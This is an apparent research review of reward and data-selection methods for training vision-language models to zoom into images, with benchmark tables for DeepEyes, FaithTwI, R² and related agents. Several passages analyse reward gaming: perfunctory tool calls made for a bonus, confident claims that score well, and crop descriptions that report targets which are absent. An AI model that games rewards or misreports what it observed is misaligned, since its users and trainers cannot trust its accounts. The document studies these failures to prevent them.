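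| First-stage reward | Benchmarks | Benchmarks, after further training | Grids | Grids, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, no tool | 72.6 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 80.3 |
| Call bonus | 74.3 | 76.2 | 78.7 | 83.3 |
| Conditional bonus of 0.01 | 74.8 | 75.9 | 86.6 | 84.9 |
| Contrastive bonus | 75.4 | 77.1 | 83.7 | 85.4 |

The contrastive bonus did best on the benchmarks, but it scored only about a point higher than the conditional bonus. That difference could easily be chance, since the average moved between 71.8% and 74.8% with no clear pattern when the researchers varied the size of the conditional bonus.

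The grids are a more direct test because the location of every target is known. After the first stage, the crops contained on average 87% of the target cell with the contrastive bonus and 90% with the conditional bonus. After further training, these rose to 93% and 95%. On a harder task, finding the only muffin in a grid of chihuahuas, the model scored 63.0% with the contrastive bonus and 70.8% with the conditional bonus. The contrastive bonus therefore did not teach the model to place its crops better than the conditional bonus did, even though the conditional bonus is only a tiny flat reward.

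It also transferred poorly to other base models. On InternVL3.5-8B, it was five points behind the conditional bonus after the first stage and 0.6 points ahead after further training. On Gemma 4 E4B, it came last of the three rewards for tool use. Both models had learned to tell the two contexts apart without the images. InternVL, for instance, requested inaccurate boxes with round coordinates, such as 100, 100, 400, 400, which differed from the less regular coordinates of the second box. The researchers then kept the text of the call fixed and swapped only the image.

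### Checking that the model needed the crop

A model can earn the contrastive reward for a crop that it reads but doesn't need. To prevent this, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a VLM Look?*, add a second comparison. They also score only the right answer, not the surrounding text. At each zoom call, they measure the probability that the model gives to the right option in three situations: when it must answer immediately, when it receives the real crop, and when it receives a random crop of the same size. The probability for the random crop is averaged over three such crops.

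credit = the smaller of (p_real − p_now) and (p_real − p_random)

| Situation | Answer now | Real crop | Random crop | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The crop shows a sign that was illegible before | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Any crop makes the model more confident | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| The model was already sure, but a random crop confuses it | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0 |
| The crop shows the blue awning and misleads the model | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.35 |

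The second row resembles DeepEyes, whose confidence grew almost as much after a random crop as after a real one.

A call earns a bonus only if its credit is above 0.05 and the final answer is right. The bonus is half of the amount above 0.05, so the bonus in the first row is 0.15. Any other call lowers the rollout's reward by 0.05. As with the contrastive reward, the result applies to the whole rollout. The method adds five scorings for each call in a correct rollout, but none requires the model to write new reasoning.

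Peng and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B a cold start and found that only 10% to 12% of its calls then passed both comparisons. They compared several rewards from this starting point:

| Reward | V\* | Average of seven benchmarks | Calls per V\* question | V\* calls that fail either comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 80.1 | 68.9 | 1.84 | 82.1% |
| Adds real against random crop | 82.2 | 69.4 | 1.46 | 71.3% |
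| Adds real crop against answering now | 84.3 | 71.3 | 1.65 | 65.0% |
| Adds both | 89.5 | 76.1 | 1.78 | 31.4% |

Using both comparisons raised accuracy far more than using either alone, with almost no change in the number of calls. But the baseline was weak, because the cold start had lowered the seven-benchmark average from 67.7% to 65.0%, and rewarding right answers then brought it only slightly above the original model's.

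The last column measures what the reward targets, so some improvement there is unsurprising. A separate test is more convincing, and gives good evidence that a reward can train a model to rely on its crops. The researchers stopped each V\* rollout at its first zoom and had the model answer. For the model trained with both comparisons, the real crop raised accuracy by 6.8 points over answering at once and by 11.0 over a random crop. For the model trained on right answers alone, the real crop lowered accuracy by 1.1 points compared with answering at once and raised it by 1.7 compared with a random crop.

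Peng and colleagues acknowledge that forcing an immediate answer for comparison interrupts a model that has just decided to zoom, and that the interruption itself may lower the score. The crop could therefore appear more necessary than it is.

### Credit for finding the next place to look

A zoom can be useful even if it doesn't answer the question. A wide crop of the street might show which door belongs to the bakery, so that the next crop can enlarge the right sign. Cheng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Immediate and Prospective Credit Assignment*, reward this kind of zoom in agents that answer multiple-choice questions about medical images.

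Their immediate credit is essentially the same as the credit in the table of four situations above. Their prospective credit looks one action further ahead:

1. With the real crop in its context, the model proposes eight next actions. Each is either another zoom or a decision to stop.
2. With random crops in place of the real one, it proposes eight more.
3. The software carries out all sixteen in the context with the real crop and measures the probability of the right option after each.
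4. It subtracts the average for the second set from the average for the first.

All sixteen actions run in the same context, so the difference reflects where the model chose to look next, not what it had already learned from the first crop. The first set must also do better than both answering at once and continuing from before the zoom. The prospective credit is the smaller of the difference from step 4 and this second gain. The method then takes the larger of the immediate and prospective credits and moves it 0.05 closer to zero.

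Cheng and colleagues report the numbers for a pathology question from training. The right option had a probability of 0.672 before the zoom, 0.484 after it, and 0.549 on average after random crops, so the immediate credit was −0.19. But the actions the model proposed after the real crop led to an average of 0.851, compared with 0.713 for those proposed after random crops. The difference of 0.138 gave the zoom a final credit of 0.088. The model answered correctly after four zooms.

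Training multiplies this credit by 0.2 and adds the result to the advantage of the tokens in that tool call. All other tokens keep the ordinary advantage from the final answer. A helpful zoom can therefore gain credit, and an unhelpful one can lose it, whether or not the final answer is right. In one rollout about the site of a dislocation, zooming lowered the probability of the right option from 0.82 to 0.50. The call received a credit of −0.27, although the final answer was right.

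So that the model practises zooming, the software begins a zoom call in half of the rollouts and lets the model choose the box. Cheng and colleagues trained the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL on about 10,000 questions. The larger model averaged 56.7% accuracy on four medical benchmarks when only right answers were rewarded, 59.5% with immediate credit added, and 62.5% with both credits.

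The trained model rarely zoomed, averaging 0.4 to 0.5 calls per question out of a maximum of four. MedVR, another medical zoom agent that the researchers trained on the same questions, averaged more than two. The few zooms the model made seem to have helped, since it scored 75.1% with the tool and 67.2% without it on the two benchmarks that supplied the training questions. The version that learned from right answers alone scored 67.7% with the tool and 67.3% without it.

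It is less clear that prospective credit works for the reason the researchers give. When they allowed only one zoom, so there was no next zoom to guide, the model with both credits still beat the one with immediate credit alone by 3.7 points on those two benchmarks, almost as much as when they allowed four. The first crops weren't noticeably better either. When an untrained Qwen3-VL answered from the crops each model had chosen, its accuracy differed by only 0.2 points after one crop and 1.2 after two. The rest of the gain could come from better decisions about when to zoom or better reading of the crops. It could also be chance, because the reported error margins cover repeated tests of one trained model, not repeated training.

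This method needs much more computation per zoom than the previous two. A single zoom can require 24 extra proposals and 29 scorings. Training the larger model took 37.1 hours on one GPU. Halving the number of proposals saved 2.4 hours and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. The credit estimates are also noisy. When the researchers repeatedly computed the credit for the same zooms, about 18% of the results had a different sign (positive, negative or zero) from a more precise estimate.

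### Credit for the choice of box

*Learning Where to Look* (2026) also gives separate credit to the tokens of the tool call, using a method called Observation Policy Optimization. However, it relies on an outside judge instead of measuring how the crop affects the model's predictions. The judge, Qwen3-VL-Max, receives the question, the right answer and the crop, and labels the evidence in the crop as sufficient, partial or insufficient. The method compares crops more fairly than other judge-based rewards do.

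Two of the eight training rollouts for each question start from scratch. The software looks for zoom calls where the model was unusually uncertain about the coordinates. It keeps everything before such a call and has the model write new calls from that point, discarding boxes that overlap too much with earlier ones. AXPO resamples calls in a similar way but scores them by the final answer. The method described here scores the three labels as 1, 0 and −1 and compares each crop only with others from the same starting point.

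Suppose four crops show the whole bakery sign, half of it, the awning and the sky. Their scores are 1, 0, −1 and −1, with a mean of −0.25. The method subtracts the mean from each score, which gives +1.25, +0.25, −0.75 and −0.75, and then divides by the standard deviation. The results replace the ordinary advantage for the tokens that specify the crop, including the coordinates and the label.

All other tokens still get a DeepEyes-style reward with a large conditional bonus. If the model crops the awning and guesses "green", training discourages the box but reinforces the text after it, even if the model claims there to see the sign. If the model crops the whole sign and misreads it as blue, training reinforces the box and discourages the misreading. The box gets appropriate credit in both cases, but this method would not detect a perfunctory call with a good box.

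The researchers compared the method with ordinary DeepEyes-style training on the same questions:

| Base model | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.8 → 88.5 | 71.5 → 74.0 | 68.0 → 68.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 82.7 → 85.9 | 71.5 → 78.4 | 71.1 → 76.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.1 → 92.7 | 82.4 → 85.5 | 77.8 → 80.8 |

Accuracy improved in every comparison, though in one the gain was almost zero. For the 2-billion-parameter model, applying the judge's score to the whole rollout instead of the crop tokens lowered accuracy by about two points on each benchmark. The improvement therefore seems to depend on which tokens receive the score as well as on having a judge.

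The number of rollouts stays at eight, so the main extra work is judging each compared crop. *Learning Where to Look* doesn't report how much longer training takes or how many calls the trained models make.

Better crops could also help larger models. The researchers examined 50 failures on V\* by three of them, Qwen3-VL-32B, Qwen3.7-Max and Kimi K3, and attributed 41 to the model not obtaining the visual evidence it needed.

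### Misleading, ignored and misread crops

A reward for any change in the model's predictions would also reward misleading crops, such as one where the awning leads the model to predict that the sign is blue. All four methods guard against this by using the right answer. The contrastive reward and the method of Peng and colleagues give a bonus only when the final answer is correct. Cheng and colleagues also give credit in rollouts that end in a wrong answer, but they base it on the probability of the right option, which a misleading crop lowers. In Observation Policy Optimization, the judge is given the right answer.

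Models that already ignore their crops are harder to train this way. If the real crop and a random one lead to the same predictions, every call gets a credit near zero, so training can't favor good crops over bad ones. The methods that compare predictions need at least some calls where the crop changes the prediction. Peng and colleagues had such calls from the start, though they were only about one in nine. Cheng and colleagues began with Qwen3-VL, which had learned to zoom before its release. None of the teams tried to repair a model like the released DeepEyes.

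In principle, the contrastive reward should encourage accurate reading. A model that reports the target in every crop would gain little, because that report would be about as likely after either crop. A model that reports no target in a good crop would lose reward, because that report is more likely after the other crop. But the run with only non-overlapping boxes shows that a model can also learn to make confident claims that score well. Peng et al. and Cheng et al. score the answer as soon as the crop arrives, before the model describes it, so a false description doesn't lower the reward if the final answer is right.

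The published tests measure accuracy and the placement of crops, and Peng and colleagues also measure reliance on the crops. None of the tests requires the model to say whether a chosen crop contains the target, as Zhao and colleagues' test did. Cheng and colleagues do report one case where their trained model misread a crop. The crop, from a CT scan, fully covered a marked lesion in the spine, but the model kept its earlier description, which gave the wrong lesion type and location.

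## Choosing training questions that need a zoom

Developers can change what a zoom agent learns by changing its training questions, without rewarding crops. If a model can answer from the full photograph, a rollout that doesn't use its crop can still get the full reward, so several teams have tried to pick questions that need a zoom.

### Filters applied before training

Zheng and colleagues filtered DeepEyes's questions once, before training. They had Qwen2.5-VL-7B answer each question eight times and dropped the questions it always or never got right. They kept a photographic search question only if the model also answered it wrongly from the full photograph but correctly when given the annotated region. They didn't apply this second test to charts or reasoning problems, so it covered only about 47% of the final training set.

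The researchers also trained on the photographic questions alone, with and without filtering:

| Training questions | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 71.2 | 68.8 | 65.3 |
| Photographic, unfiltered | 86.9 | 68.9 | 67.3 |
| Photographic, filtered | 91.6 | 74.1 | 71.0 |

Filtering added between 4 and 5 points on each benchmark. Most of the total improvement on V\* came without the filter, while almost all of the improvement on HR-Bench 4K depended on it. The filter also removed questions with wrong or uncheckable answers, so some of the gain may be unrelated to zooming. The released DeepEyes scores about the same with and without its tool, so training on questions that needed a zoom was not enough to make the model depend on zooming.

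CodeV's filter was much looser. Hou and colleagues also had Qwen2.5-VL-7B answer each question eight times, but dropped only those it got right more than 90% of the time, which with eight attempts means every time. They wanted to avoid wasting computation on groups of rollouts with identical rewards, and relied on their judge to encourage useful crops. For DeepEyesV2, Hong and colleagues used hard questions that the base model could solve with tools for reinforcement learning, and put those it couldn't solve even with tools into the cold start.

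All these filters test a model that training then changes. When Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes's training, its accuracy on V\* without the tool rose by more than 11 points. Some questions that needed a zoom at the start must have become answerable from the full photograph, and the model could then earn full reward on them even when its crops were useless. A filter can also be wrong from the start if it tests a different model from the one in training. *AdaTooler-V* (2025) uses a single reference model to estimate how much tools help on each question, and lists this as a limitation.

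### Examples that a smaller model can follow

The same mismatch affects the cold start, because its example rollouts often come from a much stronger model. *OpenVisTool* (2026) warns, much as Su and colleagues do, that a student can learn perfunctory calls from a teacher that didn't need its tools.

Another problem, raised by Mao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *ToolVision*, is that a student model may be unable to do what its teacher does. A strong model can write accurate coordinates for a tiny sign because it can already make out the sign. An 8-billion-parameter student copies the habit of writing coordinates but gets them wrong. Their agent, built on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, therefore has tools besides cropping, including a text reader, an object counter and a detector that finds objects from a description.

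To build the cold start, a large model proposes tool calls for questions that the student's base model fails, and software runs them. After each call, a committee of eight models, some of them about the student's size, tries to answer the question from everything returned so far:

evidence gain = committee's score after the call − committee's score before it

If two of the eight can name the sign's colour from the street photograph and seven can after a crop of the sign, the gain is 5/8. A crop of the awning would probably produce no gain. The software abandons a line of attempts as soon as the score falls, or after two calls in a row with no gain, and keeps only rollouts that end in a right answer. One of the rollouts it kept answered a question about what time a clock tower showed. The clock face covered about 50 by 51 pixels, and the rollout cropped it with the detector, enlarged the crop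 and then sharpened it.

For comparison, Mao and colleagues also trained a version on the large model's own rollouts, filtered only for correct answers and tool calls that ran.

| Training | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77.5 | 72.4 | 68.1 |
| Teacher's rollouts | 59.7 | 65.9 | 60.8 |
| Committee-checked rollouts | 77.0 | 74.3 | 69.5 |
| Teacher's rollouts, then reinforcement learning | 83.8 | 78.9 | 75.3 |
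| Committee-checked rollouts, then reinforcement learning | 85.9 | 81.4 | 75.9 |

Copying the teacher lowered the model's score on V\* by almost 18 points. The model cropped on 54% to 74% of the questions in these benchmarks, compared with 35% to 41% for the other version, and never used the detector to aim. Reinforcement learning then reduced the gap between the two versions from 17 points to 2 on V\* and from 9 to less than 1 on HR-Bench 8K, so the committee made much less difference to the finished agent than to the cold start.

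### A bonus only where tools help

For reinforcement learning, Mao and colleagues kept a conditional bonus but limited it to questions on which tools seemed to help. They tested the model once, after its cold start, by having it answer each question sixteen times without tools. If it was right eight times or fewer, it tried the question eight more times with optional tools.

| Right without tools, out of 16 | With tools available, out of 8 | Bonus |
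|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | At least 2 right after a call, at most 1 right without a call | 0.5 |
| 0 to 8 | Exactly 1 right after a call | 0.2 |
| 9 to 15 | Not tested | 0 |

The training set leaves out questions that the model always solved without tools, and hard questions where tools didn't clearly help. It contains 24,921 questions. About 60% of them carry a bonus, which a rollout earns only if it calls a tool, none of its calls fails and its answer is right.

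When the researchers removed the bonus, tool calls fell to zero while the total reward kept rising. When they gave a bonus of 0.2 on every question, the model scored 77.0% on V\*, no better than after its cold start, and 68.6% on HR-Bench 8K. It also made more pointless calls, such as displaying the original image again. With the targeted bonus, it scored 85.9% and 75.9%. This bonus was also larger on the questions where tools helped most, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of withholding it on other questions.

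The test can reward questions on which the model calls a tool out of habit rather than need. Suppose a model gets a question right in eight of sixteen attempts without tools. If it then calls a tool whenever one is available and ignores the result, it will be right in about four of eight attempts, all of them after a call, and the question will get the full bonus. Mao and colleagues argue that a model able to answer directly will do so at this stage, since no reward has yet favoured calls. However, the version that copied its teacher suggests that a cold start alone can create the habit.

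The bonuses also stay fixed throughout training, so they become outdated, as any other filter does. The results provide little evidence about cropping itself, because the trained agent almost never wrote its own crop coordinates. On V\*, it left the search to the detector in 72% of questions.

### Questions about small objects

Zhao and colleagues built an agent called FaithTwI on the idea that training questions should change as the model improves. They first generated about 13,000 questions that are hard to answer without zooming.

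Their software divides each large image into overlapping tiles of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. A 27-billion-parameter model lists the kinds of object in each tile, and a segmentation model, SAM 3, draws boxes around them. The software keeps only objects that fit within 64 by 64 pixels, so the bakery sign, at 40 by 30, would qualify.

The large model then receives a close-up of the object, a wider crop and a small version of the whole image, and writes a question about a detail such as a colour, a word or a material. Other questions ask how two small objects are placed relative to each other. Each question has to pass three checks:

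- **The target is unambiguous.** The large model receives a view with numbered boxes and must pick out exactly the intended object. If it picks another, it rewrites the question.
- **The answer is reliable.** The model answers several times from the close-ups without access to the draft answer, then settles on a final one or rejects the question.
- **Nobody could guess it.** The model tries to answer without the image, and the question fails if it succeeds too often.

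The last check is imperfect. One accepted question asks where a blue crossing sign is relative to a red circular one. The reference answer is "below and slightly to the right", but some blind guesses were "below", and the pipeline accepts that as a partial answer.

About 7.5% of the questions have no answer. To make one from the bakery question, the software would blur the sign, fill it with grey or paste another part of the street over it. Every later crop comes from the edited photograph, so zooming can't recover the sign, and the right response is that the answer cannot be determined. A model that zooms in on the patch and reports a green sign gets no reward for its answer. These questions directly reward the model for noticing that the target is missing, which ordinary questions rarely do.

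A model could learn to spot the edit instead of noticing that the sign is missing. To prevent this, each training batch of 384 questions includes 16 unanswerable ones and 16 with a similar edit that doesn't change the answer. The edits can still be noticeable. In one published example, the pasted patch has visible seams and removes a person whom the question still describes as standing there.

### Selecting questions with the current model

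At every training step, Zhao and colleagues have the current model answer each candidate question in two ways without calling the tool. It receives either the full image alone, or the full image and the correct crop. The question enters training if:

accuracy with the correct crop − accuracy with the full image alone ≥ δ

Here δ is the smallest benefit that counts. Suppose it is 0.25 and the model answers the bakery question eight times each way:

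| Stage of training | Full photograph | With the correct crop | Difference | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 of 8 right | 7 of 8 right | 0.75 | Yes |
| Late | 7 of 8 right | 8 of 8 right | 0.125 | No |

Early in training, a model that ignores its crop will usually get this question wrong, so training favours reading a good crop. Later, the model is better at reading small signs in the full photograph, and a rollout with a useless crop would be right seven times in eight. The rule removes the question before training can reward many such rollouts. It also removes questions that the model fails even with the correct crop.

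FaithTwI uses the crop only for this test. During the training rollouts, the model receives the photograph and the question, and has to find the sign itself. ToolVision counts a question as needing tools only if the model already succeeds with them, but FaithTwI's rule can select a question on which the model would benefit from a good crop but can't yet place one. The model can then practice placing crops, although it learns nothing from a question on which all its rollouts fail. FaithTwI's rule also requires a box for every target, while ToolVision's test needs only the question and its answer.

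About 23% of the questions the software checked over 40 steps passed. It checked 966 to 1,339 candidates per step in the first ten steps and 1,034 to 1,633 in the last ten, so questions that needed a zoom became only slightly scarcer. This suggests that a filter applied once, before training, would not have gone badly out of date in such a short run. Zhao and colleagues didn't train a version with a one-time filter, so their results don't show how much the repeated checks contributed.

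### A reward for answering without the tool

The selection rule depends on a fair measure of how well the model answers without zooming. A model that zooms on everything gets little practice at answering directly, so it may score lower on this test than it could with more practice. The rule would then keep questions that don't need a zoom.

Zhao and colleagues therefore give extra reward for right answers reached without a tool call, but only on questions the model can already answer that way. They sample twelve rollouts per question and require at least half of them to be right and at least a quarter to be right without a tool call.

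| Right after zooming | Right without zooming | Wrong | Extra reward for right direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 4 | No, because fewer than three direct answers are right |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | No, because fewer than six answers are right |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | Yes |

A right answer earns 0.9 and the extra reward adds 0.2, so a right direct answer in the last row earns 1.1. Unanswerable questions never qualify for the extra reward, because a model could otherwise collect it without looking for the target, by declaring that the question has no answer.

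This is close to a conditional bonus in reverse, and it can discourage zooming even when zooming improves accuracy. Once a question meets both thresholds, answers that use a zoom have to be right 22% more often than direct answers, in relative terms, to earn the same average reward. If direct answers are right 85% of the time, they earn about 0.94 on average, while a model that zoomed and was always right would earn only 0.90. On a training set with many such questions, the model would soon learn to stop zooming.

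The selection rule keeps out most questions that don't need a zoom. When the researchers removed the rule but kept the extra reward, the tool-call rate fell below 1% by step 24. When they used DeepEyes's questions, also without selection, the rate fell below 1% by step 13. With both the rule and the reward, the model still called the tool in 88.8% of rollouts at the end of training.

The version with neither earned rewards only for right answers and correct format, yet it ended with a call rate of 98.3%. The same kind of training led Su and colleagues' model into the learning trap, even after a cold start. The generated questions are the most likely reason for the high rate, since they ask about objects so small that answering directly often fails.

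### Accuracy with and without the tool

FaithTwI uses the same base model as DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner and CodeV, but gains much more from its tool than they do. On HR-Bench 8K, it scores 77.3% with the tool and 71.5% without it. At the start of reinforcement learning, using the tool lowered its score from 68.8% to 62.4%.

Its accuracy therefore rose by 14.9 points with the tool available but by only 2.7 without it. The other 12.2 points came from the change in the gap between the two, although about half of that change only made up for the tool lowering accuracy at first. In Ma and colleagues' experiment with the same base model, most of the improvement came from better accuracy without the tool.

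Zhao and colleagues also trained versions that each lacked one or two parts of the method:

| Version | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K | ZoomBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 90.1 | 79.5 | 77.3 | 56.8 |
| No selection | 86.4 | 75.1 | 71.5 | 48.2 |
| No tool-free reward | 90.1 | 78.8 | 74.8 | 56.3 |
| No selection and no tool-free reward | 90.1 | 77.6 | 71.9 | 55.5 |
| DeepEyes's questions, no selection | 85.5 | 75.6 | 69.0 | 49.5 |
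| No tool in training or testing | 86.9 | 76.1 | 70.6 | 51.0 |
| No unanswerable questions | 89.4 | 79.5 | 74.6 | 55.5 |
| No cold start | 88.0 | 75.9 | 73.3 | 52.9 |

The model that trained and answered with the tool scored 3 to 7 points higher than the version that did both without it. Ma and colleagues found a difference of about 1 point when they made the same comparison with this base model. The two studies used different benchmarks and training, but the larger gain is good evidence that zooming can become useful to a model that had previously gained almost nothing from it.

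Comparing the two versions trained without the tool-free reward gives a fairer measure of selection alone than the second row of the table. Selection looks essential in that row because the tool-free reward had caused that version to stop zooming. Without the reward, selection added nothing on V\*, about 1 point on HR-Bench 4K and ZoomBench, and 3 points on HR-Bench 8K. Adding the reward to selection brought another 2.5 points on HR-Bench 8K and less than 1 on the others. These are single training runs and the sampling error on HR-Bench is about 3 points, so only the combined effect on HR-Bench 8K, at 5.4 points, is large enough to take seriously.

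ZwZ-7B, which learned from crops but answers from the full image without zooming, is still a strong competitor. It scores 55.6% on ZoomBench and matches or slightly beats FaithTwI on the two versions of MME-RealWorld. FaithTwI's clearest lead is on HR-Bench, at about 4 points on each version. FaithTwI's method also worked with two newer base models of 4 billion parameters. With Qwen3-VL-4B, it reached 66.3% on ZoomBench, more than 10 points above the best of the other models that Zhao and colleagues list for that base.

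### Where the accurate reading came from

FaithTwI also correctly identified whether a crop contained the target 94.5% of the time, far more often than the three earlier agents. Human annotators found that when its first crop showed the wrong place, it detected the error and zoomed again in 92.4% of cases, while DeepEyes never did.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the failures of earlier agents to training questions that didn't require a zoom. Their own comparisons support this only in part:

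| Version | Denied a target that was there | Reported an absent target | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 8.7% | 2.2% | 94.5% |
| No tool-free reward | 9.8% | 4.9% | 92.6% |
| No selection and no tool-free reward | 8.9% | 7.4% | 91.9% |
| No unanswerable questions | 13.3% | 3.7% | 91.5% |
| No cold start | 0.0% | 96.3% | 51.9% |

Selection and the tool-free reward together cut false sightings from 7.4% to 2.2%, but the model was already right 91.9% of the time without either. Selection, the tool-free reward and the unanswerable questions did not teach the model to read its crops when it was trained without the cold start. It still reported the target in almost every crop that lacked it, much as DeepEyes does.

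The cold start used only about 1,000 examples, compared with CodeV's 333,000, but it taught exactly the skill that the test measures. After each crop, the example text describes what the crop shows and says whether the target is fully visible, partly visible or missing. The larger model that wrote this text also checked it against each crop. Some examples begin with a zoom that misses the target, and others end with the conclusion that the question has no answer, after searches in two or three places. The cold start therefore supervises the reasoning directly, so Zhao and colleagues' statement that their method doesn't do this is true only of the rewards.

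The unanswerable questions affected final answers more than recognition. Without them, the score on HaloQuest, a test of whether models make things up about an image, fell from 70.7% to 31.7%. On VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, the score fell from 57.1% to 40.3%. Removing both selection and the tool-free reward lowered the scores less, by about 9 points on HaloQuest and 6 on VizWiz.

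The choice of questions may still matter for keeping the skill. Pixel Reasoner's cold start also included wrong crops followed by corrections, yet the finished model reported seeing the target in most crops that missed it. Its examples may have been less explicit about what each crop showed, or the model may have lost the skill during later training on easier questions. Zhao and colleagues don't report how well their model recognised targets straight after the cold start, and the version trained on DeepEyes's easier questions had stopped zooming by step 13, so their experiments can't separate these explanations. A better test would use the same cold start and DeepEyes's questions, but drop the extra reward for direct answers. If the model kept zooming but more often reported targets that weren't in the crop, the questions would be the likely cause.

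## Discouraging zooms that add nothing

An agent can crop the right place, read the crop correctly and answer from it even when it didn't need to zoom. A grounding check such as CodeV's doesn't detect this, and would reward a crop of a 900-pixel bakery sign as much as a crop of a tiny one. A crop's relevance depends on what it shows, but whether it was needed also depends on the photograph's resolution, any earlier crops and how well the model reads.

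Peng and colleagues measured how often their cold-start model used crops it didn't need. They looked at calls whose crops raised the probability of the right answer more than random crops did, which suggests that the model was using them. Only 54% to 78% of these calls also improved on answering immediately, so the model didn't need the crops from the rest.

### Labelling calls by necessity

In *R²*, Zhao, Wang and Yang (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Flash label individual tool calls that Qwen3-VL-8B made on VisualProbe and ZoomBench. For each call, Gemini received the question, the original image, the earlier reasoning and crops, the tool request, the new crop and the response that followed. It did not receive the correct answer or anything from later in the rollout. The prompt told it to compare the crop with what a careful reader could already make out.

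| Label | Meaning | In the bakery example |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | The crop makes a relevant detail clear that was hard to make out before | The sign is 40 pixels wide |
| Possibly redundant | The crop confirms or clarifies a detail, but the earlier images may have been enough | The sign is small, but its colour is just visible |
| Redundant | The decisive detail was already clear, or the crop adds nothing relevant | The sign is 900 pixels wide, or the crop shows the sky |

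A fourth label, "unclear", covers calls with too little evidence to decide. A crop can be necessary even if the model then misreads it.

Gemini labelled 29% of 836 calls on VisualProbe and 14% of 919 on ZoomBench as redundant, not counting those it labelled possibly redundant. VisualProbe's cluttered scenes are hard to search, so many of its redundant crops may have missed the target. The rates are also rough, because people who labelled 93 of the ZoomBench calls agreed with Gemini 74% of the time, with redundant and possibly redundant treated as one class.

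A careful reader's standard can also be too strict for a small model. If a person can barely make out the sign but an 8-billion-parameter model can't, Gemini may label the crop redundant even though the model needed it. Peng and colleagues' comparison would count that crop as needed because it uses the model's own probabilities.

### Detecting redundancy during training

For training, Zhao, Wang and Yang replaced the labels with a score that needs no second model. The software takes the reasoning that the model wrote after a crop and computes its probability again with three random crops in place of the real one:

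dependency = average log-probability per token with the real crop − the same average with random crops

This resembles the contrastive reward, but here a low score leads to a penalty. The software flags calls that score below a threshold, which was chosen to flag about 30% of calls early in training.

In a random pair of one necessary and one redundant call, the necessary call has the higher score 77% of the time on VisualProbe and 64% of the time on ZoomBench, compared with 50% by chance. In a version that used noise instead of random crops, 62% of the lowest-scoring fifth of calls on VisualProbe were redundant. On ZoomBench, 19% were, slightly more than the 14% among all calls.

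The match is weak partly because the score measures how much the model relies on a crop, not whether it needed one. Suppose the model crops the 900-pixel sign and writes, "The crop shows a green sign with white letters." The model would be unlikely to write that after a crop of the sky, so the needless call gets a high score. A necessary crop that the model ignores gets a low score. The score is therefore better suited to finding perfunctory calls than redundant ones.

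R² adds a second signal for whole questions. Before training, Qwen3-VL-8B answers each question five times with the tool and five times without. If at least four of the five answers are right in each condition, the question counts as independent of the tool, and R² penalizes every tool call on it. By the same test, 63% of V\* questions and 68% of HR-Bench 4K questions are independent of the tool. No V\* question clearly benefited from the tool, but 12% did when the with-tool answers came from Mini-o3 instead, so the classification depends on the model as much as on the question.

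### Why a flat cost brings back collapse

The simplest restraint is to subtract a fixed amount for every call. If each zooming rollout makes one call, the earlier formula becomes:

average advantage of zooming = (1 − q) × (p_zoom − p_direct − cost)

The table shows the average advantage of rollouts that zoom, in groups of eight where four zoom once and the penalty for zooming is 0.1. In the last column, the software compares penalties only among right answers and doesn't penalize wrong ones for zooming.

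| Bakery question | No cost | Flat cost | Cost compared among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legible sign: all eight are right | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Illegible sign: all eight are wrong | 0 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Illegible sign: one zoom is right | +0.125 | +0.075 | +0.125 |
| Illegible sign: one zoom and one lucky direct guess are right | 0 | −0.05 | −0.0125 |

A flat penalty works as intended on the legible sign. But the second row is typical of a model that is new to the tool and still crops badly. Without a penalty, the model learns nothing from that group, but with the flat penalty it learns not to zoom on a question that needs a zoom. The original GRPO makes this worse because it divides the advantage by the standard deviation, which turns −0.05 into −1.

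Pixel Reasoner's penalty avoids part of the problem by applying only to calls after the first, but this leaves one needless zoom per question unpenalized. Comparing penalties only among correct answers is less likely to discourage clumsy zooms, though the last row shows that it still discourages them slightly when the model can guess the answer.

### Charging only right answers

R² uses this kind of comparison. Each flagged call adds 1 to the penalty, and each call on a question that doesn't depend on the tool adds another 0.5. To save computation, the software scores one call per rollout and applies the result to the others. When two answers are both right, one extra flagged call lowers an answer's advantage by 0.05 relative to the other.

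Compared with ordinary GRPO on the same questions, this reduced tool calls from 1.13 to 0.99 per question, averaged over seven benchmarks, while accuracy stayed at about 68%. The new model got six fewer questions right on V\*, but its accuracy on VisualProbe was 43.9%, up from 41.4%. The largest gain came on questions where the tool had harmed the original model's performance. The new model got 61% of these right, compared with 48% for ordinary GRPO, a difference of only 23 answers out of 166.

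The trained model still makes about one call per question on every benchmark, including 0.97 on questions that are independent of the tool. Training mostly removed second calls and left most needless first calls in place. Zhao, Wang and Yang acknowledge that reducing repeated crops doesn't show that a model can decide whether to zoom at all.

A harsher version, which counted every successful call as redundant, came closer to that. It made only 0.27 calls on questions that are independent of the tool, with no loss of accuracy, and 0.74 on questions that benefit from it. But accuracy on the questions that benefit was 70.7%, against 77.2% for the standard version, so it also skipped some zooms it needed.

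*Act Wisely* (Yan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) also compares only right answers. Its agent, Metis, crops images by writing code and can search the web. A right answer gets an efficiency score of 1 with no tool calls, 0.5 with one and 0.33 with two. If at least two answers in the group are right, the software computes a separate advantage from these scores and adds it with a weight of 0.15.

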